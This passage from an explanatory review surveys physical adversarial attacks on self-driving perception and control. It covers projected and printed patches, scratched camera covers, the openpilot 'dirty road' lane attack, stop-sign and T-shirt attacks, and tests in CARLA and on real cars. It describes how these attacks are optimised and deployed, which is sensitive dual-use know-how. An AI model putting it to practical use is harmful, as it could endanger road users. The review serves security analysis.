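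A projected pattern fooled the small version of Depth Anything v2. The researchers tried to make a locker blend into the wall behind it, and the pattern removed about 69% of the estimated difference in depth between the two. But the search allowed for up to 54,400 trial projections on an indoor scale model, one-twelfth of full size, and a real street would not stay still for that many trials. The light was also plainly visible, and a projector can brighten a surface but not darken it.

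In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) engraved small scratches on the camera's protective cover instead of changing the scene. When a bright light such as a headlamp shines through a scratch, it creates a streak across the image, and a streak over a vehicle can change that vehicle's estimated distance. They used optimisation to choose the geometry of two scratches, and the same two scratches had to work on a whole sequence of frames.

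In digital tests on nuScenes, another public collection of driving recordings, the optimised scratches made vehicles appear up to 32% closer or 36% farther. At 20 metres, a 36% shift would be about 7 metres, similar to the error in Cheng's road test. Random scratches had a smaller effect in every condition. Scratches optimised on one set of scenes kept between 24% and 92% of their effect on new scenes, provided the target vehicle was at a similar distance and angle.

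The researchers then filmed a parked SUV with two cameras, one behind a scratched cover and one behind a clean cover. They gave the images to a network that detects objects in 3D. At night, the scratches increased the estimated distance by up to 16.9%. With the light shining straight at the camera, the network failed to detect the SUV in every frame filmed through the scratched cover, compared with 6.1% of frames filmed through the clean one. The attacker must reach the car beforehand, and the effect appears only when a light is in the right place.

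### Whether a second camera helps

Two cameras side by side remove the ambiguity between size and distance. The same point appears at slightly different horizontal positions in the two images, and this difference, the disparity d, gives the distance directly:

z = f · b / d

Here b is the distance between the cameras. With the same focal length of 720 pixels and cameras 54 centimetres apart, an object at 20 metres has a disparity of about 19 pixels, whether it is a car or a van. A pattern can therefore no longer succeed just by making an object look like a distant one.

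A printed patch can still interfere with the matching. If its texture repeats every 10 pixels, each piece of it in the left image could plausibly match several places in the right one, as happens with stripes in optical flow. A match off by one repetition would reduce the disparity from 19 pixels to 9 and increase the estimated distance from 20 metres to about 41.

In *DepthVanish*, Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025) found that an earlier attack built from repeated textures failed when they printed it as a patch. In a digital example with a true distance of 7 metres, a plain repeated texture gave an estimate of 7.1 metres, but adding a regular grid of gaps raised the estimate to 14.1 metres. They then optimised the texture and gaps together, and the printed patch misled both RAFT-Stereo, a stereo version of the RAFT flow network, and Intel's RealSense, a commercial depth camera.

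Liu, Kuang and colleagues (2025) compared nine stereo networks in *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation*, which shares several authors with AdvRM. They counted a pixel in the patch as wrong if its disparity was off by more than 3 pixels and more than 5%. Patches optimised pixel by pixel worked on the network they were made for but rarely on another. When patches made for one network were tested on another, fewer than a tenth of the pixels were wrong in at least 85% of the 72 pairings.

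The team then stopped adjusting pixels and searched about 44,000 combinations of simple features such as shape, colour, texture and holes. Patches with dense holes, repeated blocks and sharp edges worked best. In 60% of the pairings, the estimates for more than half of the pixels were now wrong. The patches also badly distorted the output of three conventional stereo algorithms, whereas the patches from Ranjan's group had barely affected the classical flow methods that group tested.

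Liu and colleagues tested a 0.82 by 1.2 metre patch of this kind outdoors, using two cameras on an unmanned ground vehicle. As the vehicle approached, the share of wrong pixels rose from 22% at 8 to 10 metres to 91% at 2 to 4 metres. A pixel-optimised patch reached 8% and 44% at those distances. This percentage doesn't measure how dangerous the errors were. For the pair of cameras in the example above, a 3-pixel error at 10 metres changes the estimated distance by less than a metre. The researchers also didn't test whether the wrong distances changed how the vehicle drove.

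A second camera therefore makes the attack harder but does not make the distance estimate safe. After the team retrained three of the networks on patches with holes, repeated blocks and sharp edges, the old patches caused errors in at most about 5% of pixels. A new search then found patterns that caused errors in 29% to 34% of pixels.

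## Whether fooling perception is enough to endanger a car

Tesla told Tencent Keen Security Lab in 2019 that the sticker test was "not a real-world concern", because the driver can always override Autopilot. That assumes the driver has enough time to react, and researchers have since measured whether this is true.

### Less than a second to leave the lane

In *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020), Sato, Shen and colleagues attacked openpilot, an open-source Level 2 system that owners can add to more than 80 car models by mounting a camera on the dashboard. They counted an attack as successful only if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, a common figure for drivers' average reaction time to a hazard. Leaving the lane meant drifting 0.735 metres sideways on a highway or 0.285 metres on a local road.

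One misread camera frame is not enough to endanger a car. On the cars studied, the steering angle could change by at most 0.25 degrees every 10 milliseconds, or 1.25 degrees before the next frame arrived, however extreme the false lane was. At 72 km/h, that moves the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres. But errors in the same direction compound, because each one turns the wheels further while the car is already heading off course. If the steering moved at its limit for 18 frames in a row, or 0.9 seconds, the car would drift about 0.6 metres by the same arithmetic.

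The patch therefore has to work on a whole sequence of frames, and what the camera sees in each frame depends on where the earlier errors have taken the car. Sato's group reproduced this dependence without driving the road again for every trial. They started from a recording of one normal drive:

1. They converted a recorded frame into a view from above and pasted the patch onto the road.
2. They projected the result back into the camera's view and gave it to openpilot, which detected the lane and chose a steering angle τ.
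3. A motion model, which is a set of equations for how a car responds to steering, calculated the next state from the current one: S_(t+1) = MM(S_t, τ_t). The state S consists of the car's position, heading and speed.
4. They shifted and rotated the next recorded frame to match the new state, then repeated the process.

The optimisation adjusted the patch to bend openpilot's intended path further to one side. The patch could contain only grey stains darker than lane paint and had to leave the real lane lines visible, so it looked like a dirty road repair.

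The researchers tested the patch on 40 ten-second recordings, half from highways and half from local roads, attacking once to the left and once to the right in each. In these 80 scenarios, the faintest patches succeeded 97.5% of the time and two stronger versions always did. The average time to leave the lane was at most 0.903 seconds. The researchers also compared the patch with two simpler attacks: a patch optimised over many views of a single frame, without the motion model, and the most effective solid white line they could find in the same area.

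| Length of marked road | Dirty road patch | Single-frame patch | White line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 66.3% | 0% | 2.5% |
| 18 m | 82.5% | 8.8% | 13.8% |
| 24 m | 90.8% | 21.3% | 31.3% |
| 36 m | 100% | 50.0% | 53.8% |

The white line is a stronger version of Keen Lab's stickers. It rarely worked when short, which supports the idea that false lines are dangerous mainly where real ones are missing.

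These times seriously weaken Tesla's argument. Even the minimum reaction time Jing's group assumed, 1.2 seconds, is longer than 0.9 seconds. Most drivers would also get little warning from the patch itself. Sato and colleagues showed 100 people the view 2.5 seconds before the attack would succeed, and fewer than 15% said they would take over on seeing the default patch. But a drift of 0.285 metres only brings the side of the car to the lane line, and an alert driver might still steer back before hitting anything.

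To test whether other safety features would help, the group installed openpilot on a 2019 Toyota Camry and drove it at about 45 km/h past cardboard boxes just outside the lane. The car hit the boxes in all ten trials with the attack and in none of the ten without it. The Camry's automatic emergency braking never activated. Its collision warning sounded in five trials, on average 0.46 seconds before impact.

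In these trials, the researchers recorded false lane positions from a simulated attack and fed them into openpilot after the lane detection step, without putting a patch on the road. This tested whether the rest of the car would correct a false lane, but not whether a patch on asphalt would create one for a moving camera. The evidence on physical patches comes from a printed road at 1:12 scale, where a stationary openpilot camera led to a steering angle of 24.5 degrees, close to the planned 23.4. The attack also needed white-box access, which is easy to get for openpilot because its code is public. The researchers tested no other production system.

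### Missed stop signs that cars still obeyed

Most attacks on perception, including Cheng's road test, have been shown to affect only the perception component, not the whole car's driving. Wang, Luo and colleagues measured how much such errors affect the whole car in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023). They chose three published attacks that make detectors miss stop signs, printed the altered signs at full size and filmed them at distances from 45 metres to 4 metres. They then simulated a car whose detector missed the sign as often as the real detectors had at each distance. At speeds of 40 to 56 km/h, the car never crossed the stop line illegally.

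The most successful attack fooled its detector 71.2% of the time, but this figure overstates the attack's effect. It is an average over nine distance ranges, and in the five beyond 20 metres the detector couldn't find an unaltered sign either. Averaged the same way, the detector missed the unaltered sign 66.4% of the time, so the attack added less than five percentage points.

Tracking also protected the car. Once the detector finds a sign, the tracking program keeps it in memory until the detector has missed it for many frames in a row. At 48 km/h, the simulated car needed about 15 metres to stop. Between 15 and 20 metres from the sign, one of the attacked detectors still found it in 90.4% of frames, so the sign was in memory when the car needed to brake.

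Wang's group then redesigned the attacks to account for how a car approaches a sign and brakes. A sign's size in the image, s, is inversely proportional to its distance, so the sign is small for most of the approach and large only briefly. At constant speed, the share of frames in which the sign has size s is proportional to 1/s². The new attacks used these proportions in training, instead of treating all sizes equally as the earlier ones had, and concentrated on distances between where the detector first finds the sign and the last point where the car can still brake in time.

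With both changes, the violation rate rose by about 70 percentage points on average. An attack on the detector YOLOv5 that had caused no violations now caused them in 80% of runs at 48 km/h and 100% at 56 km/h. At 40 km/h, it caused them in only 10% of runs, even after a further adjustment. A slower car can brake later, so the attack must keep working at close range, where the sign is harder to hide.

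At least one older attack did cause violations. A T-shirt pattern that hides pedestrians from detectors caused collisions in about 47% of the group's simulated runs in its original form, and in 82% after a redesign.

### Controllers that overrule the network

In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked three complete driving agents in CARLA. In these end-to-end agents, a network turns camera images directly into a planned path or driving commands, without a separate lane detection step. The tests were closed-loop, so the car's steering and braking changed what its camera recorded next. The researchers had white-box access to the networks but did not alter the rest of the agents.

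Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three agents (TCP, NEAT and Rails). On TCP and NEAT, patches designed to steer the car changed the path that the network planned, but the car stayed on course. Both agents have a rule that compares the planned path with the next GPS target on the route. If the two point in very different directions, the agent steers towards the GPS target. A conventional controller then converts the chosen direction into steering commands.

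When the researchers disabled TCP's rules, the patch pushed the car out of its lane. NEAT stayed in its lane even then, probably because of its controller. The GPS rule alone made steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town.

These agents date from 2021 and 2022, and the attacks took place at only two locations. CARLA's daylight washed out the patches' colours, so the researchers switched off lighting effects on them, which makes the stopping attacks look easier than they would be on a real road. These attacks are still a concern because a car that stops without reason may be hit from behind, but the agents resisted the more dangerous error of steering into oncoming traffic.

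### Patterns that keep up with the car

A patch beside the road is in view for only a few seconds. *Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) tried to make the effect last by putting an adversarial pattern on pedestrians' T-shirts. The pattern looked like a red camellia but was designed to make a network detect a stop sign. In closed-loop tests in the CARLA simulator, one pedestrian wearing it never made the car stop in ten runs. Two people standing still, each wearing half of a larger pattern, also failed to stop the car. When the two walked alongside the car, it stopped in up to half of the runs.

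Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Crash*, put the pattern on a screen at the back of a car driving about 12 metres ahead of the target. They used five patches, each designed to make the target steer at a particular angle, from 18 degrees left to 18 degrees right. A rear camera on the attacker's car recorded the target's response, and software switched patches to correct any deviation from the attacker's route. In CARLA, this led each of two end-to-end agents to the wrong destination on 34 of 39 routes. In a separate test on TCP, Local Gradient Smoothing, one of the filters tested on optical flow, reduced the successful attacks from 13 of 14 routes to 9. In four of the five failed attacks, the car had still followed at least 98% of the attacker's route.

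TCP is one of the agents that had resisted Wong's steering attacks. The two groups used different versions of TCP and CARLA, so it is unclear whether Sun's live corrections overcame the GPS rule. Sun and colleagues also did not report any runs behind the same car with a blank screen, which makes it hard to tell how much of the effect came from the patches rather than from having a car to follow.

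In an indoor test, they used TCP to drive a small DonkeyCar behind another vehicle with a phone screen on its back. Without a patch, the car steered almost straight. The patch for left turned the steering 20.5 degrees left on average, and the patch for right turned it 13.1 degrees right. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) also caused large steering errors in small vehicles by projecting false lane lines onto the track. Their vehicles drove at 1 to 2 metres per second, and neither study involved a full-sized car.

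Two other studies from 2026 offer weaker evidence. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) placed patches on simulated billboards and bus shelters to attack three vision-language models, which describe a scene in words and recommend an action. The models recommended the attacker's chosen action in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames. The researchers described the tests as closed-loop, but a recommendation in one frame is a component-level result, and as Wang's stop-sign tests showed, frequent errors may never affect how the car drives.

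*Off the Rails* (2026) describes a patch that succeeded against all four end-to-end planners tested on one recorded drive. Its average effect across many drives was much weaker, and one planner's score fell by no more than 3.3%. A demonstration in a single scene can greatly overstate the danger elsewhere.

It is also uncertain how well these results apply to cars on sale. Sato and colleagues knew of only one production lane-centring system with public code, openpilot. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) noted a lack of large-scale studies testing such attacks on commercial driving systems.

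### Painted walls and extra sensors

Some of the most widely seen tests on real cars used no adversarial pattern. In March 2025, the YouTuber Mark Rober drove a Tesla on Autopilot towards a foam wall painted to look like the road ahead. The car went through it without slowing, according to The Car Guide's *Tesla’s Autopilot Fooled by Wile E. Coyote, Engineer Mark Rober*. A Lexus with lidar avoided a collision in all six of Rober's tests, which also included fog and heavy rain. Some viewers objected that Rober had not used the Tesla system properly, as Hagerty's *Never Stop Driving #137* reports.

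Another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, repeated the wall test with Tesla's more capable Full Self-Driving software. A 2022 Model Y failed to detect the wall, and Paul had to brake hard on every run, according to PetaPixel's *YouTuber Tests Whether Tesla Cybertruck is Fooled by Giant Photo* (2025). A 2025 Cybertruck with newer hardware and software stopped by itself, but MotorBiscuit points out that those runs were in the evening, as the light was changing. The vehicle, computer, software and light all differed, so the cause of the improvement is uncertain. Paul's braking supports Tesla's point about overriding the system, although he knew the wall was there.

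Lidar helps against a false image because it measures the distance to a surface regardless of what is painted on it. It would help less against a false lane line, which is as flat as a real one. A map or GPS route could help in that case, as it did for TCP.

Working lidar also doesn't always make up for bad camera images. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) disrupted only the camera images of Transfuser and Interfuser, two CARLA agents that also use lidar. Continuous blur cut Transfuser's driving score from 100 to 0.13 and Interfuser's from 74.24 to 1.47. The score combines the distance completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations. The other attacks generally did less harm to Interfuser, which the researchers credited to its separate safety controller. They tested one route and simulated electronic interference and blur rather than printed patterns, so the results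 are weak evidence of how often a patch would succeed.

### Who would attack, and which cars

FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road* quotes Enrique Dans, a professor at IE Business School, who called the altered road "more akin to a booby trap" than a software bug. There are simpler ways to cause a crash, such as leaving an obstacle on the road, and they work on any car without knowledge of its software. A dirty road patch takes more preparation, but not necessarily much time on the road. Sato's group reached a success rate of 93.8% with a patch made of eight separate pieces, and estimated that two people could lay each piece in 5 to 10 seconds. The patch's main advantage over an obstacle is that it looks harmless, so it might stay in place longer and the crash might look like the car's own mistake.

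Tesla also said in 2019 that it had "never seen a single customer ever affected" by the research in Keen Lab's report. This is some evidence that attackers weren't using these methods at the time, but it covers only one company's customers. An accident caused by a disguised patch might also be hard to distinguish from an ordinary steering error.

The argument that a driver can take over does not apply to driverless vehicles. Sun and colleagues list commercial driverless services from Waymo and Baidu, and Aurora's trucks in Texas. In June 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Elon Musk said a Model Y had driven from Tesla's Austin factory to a customer with nobody aboard and no remote operator in control. If a patch fooled a car like that, only its own software and other sensors could correct the error.

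A patch on a public road could also affect many cars, because vehicles with the same software are likely to share the same weakness. Differences between networks limit this, since many depth and stereo patches transferred poorly, but updates to one company's software may offer less protection. Sato and colleagues tested patches on lane detection networks from three versions of openpilot, and patches made for one version worked on another 63% of the time on average.
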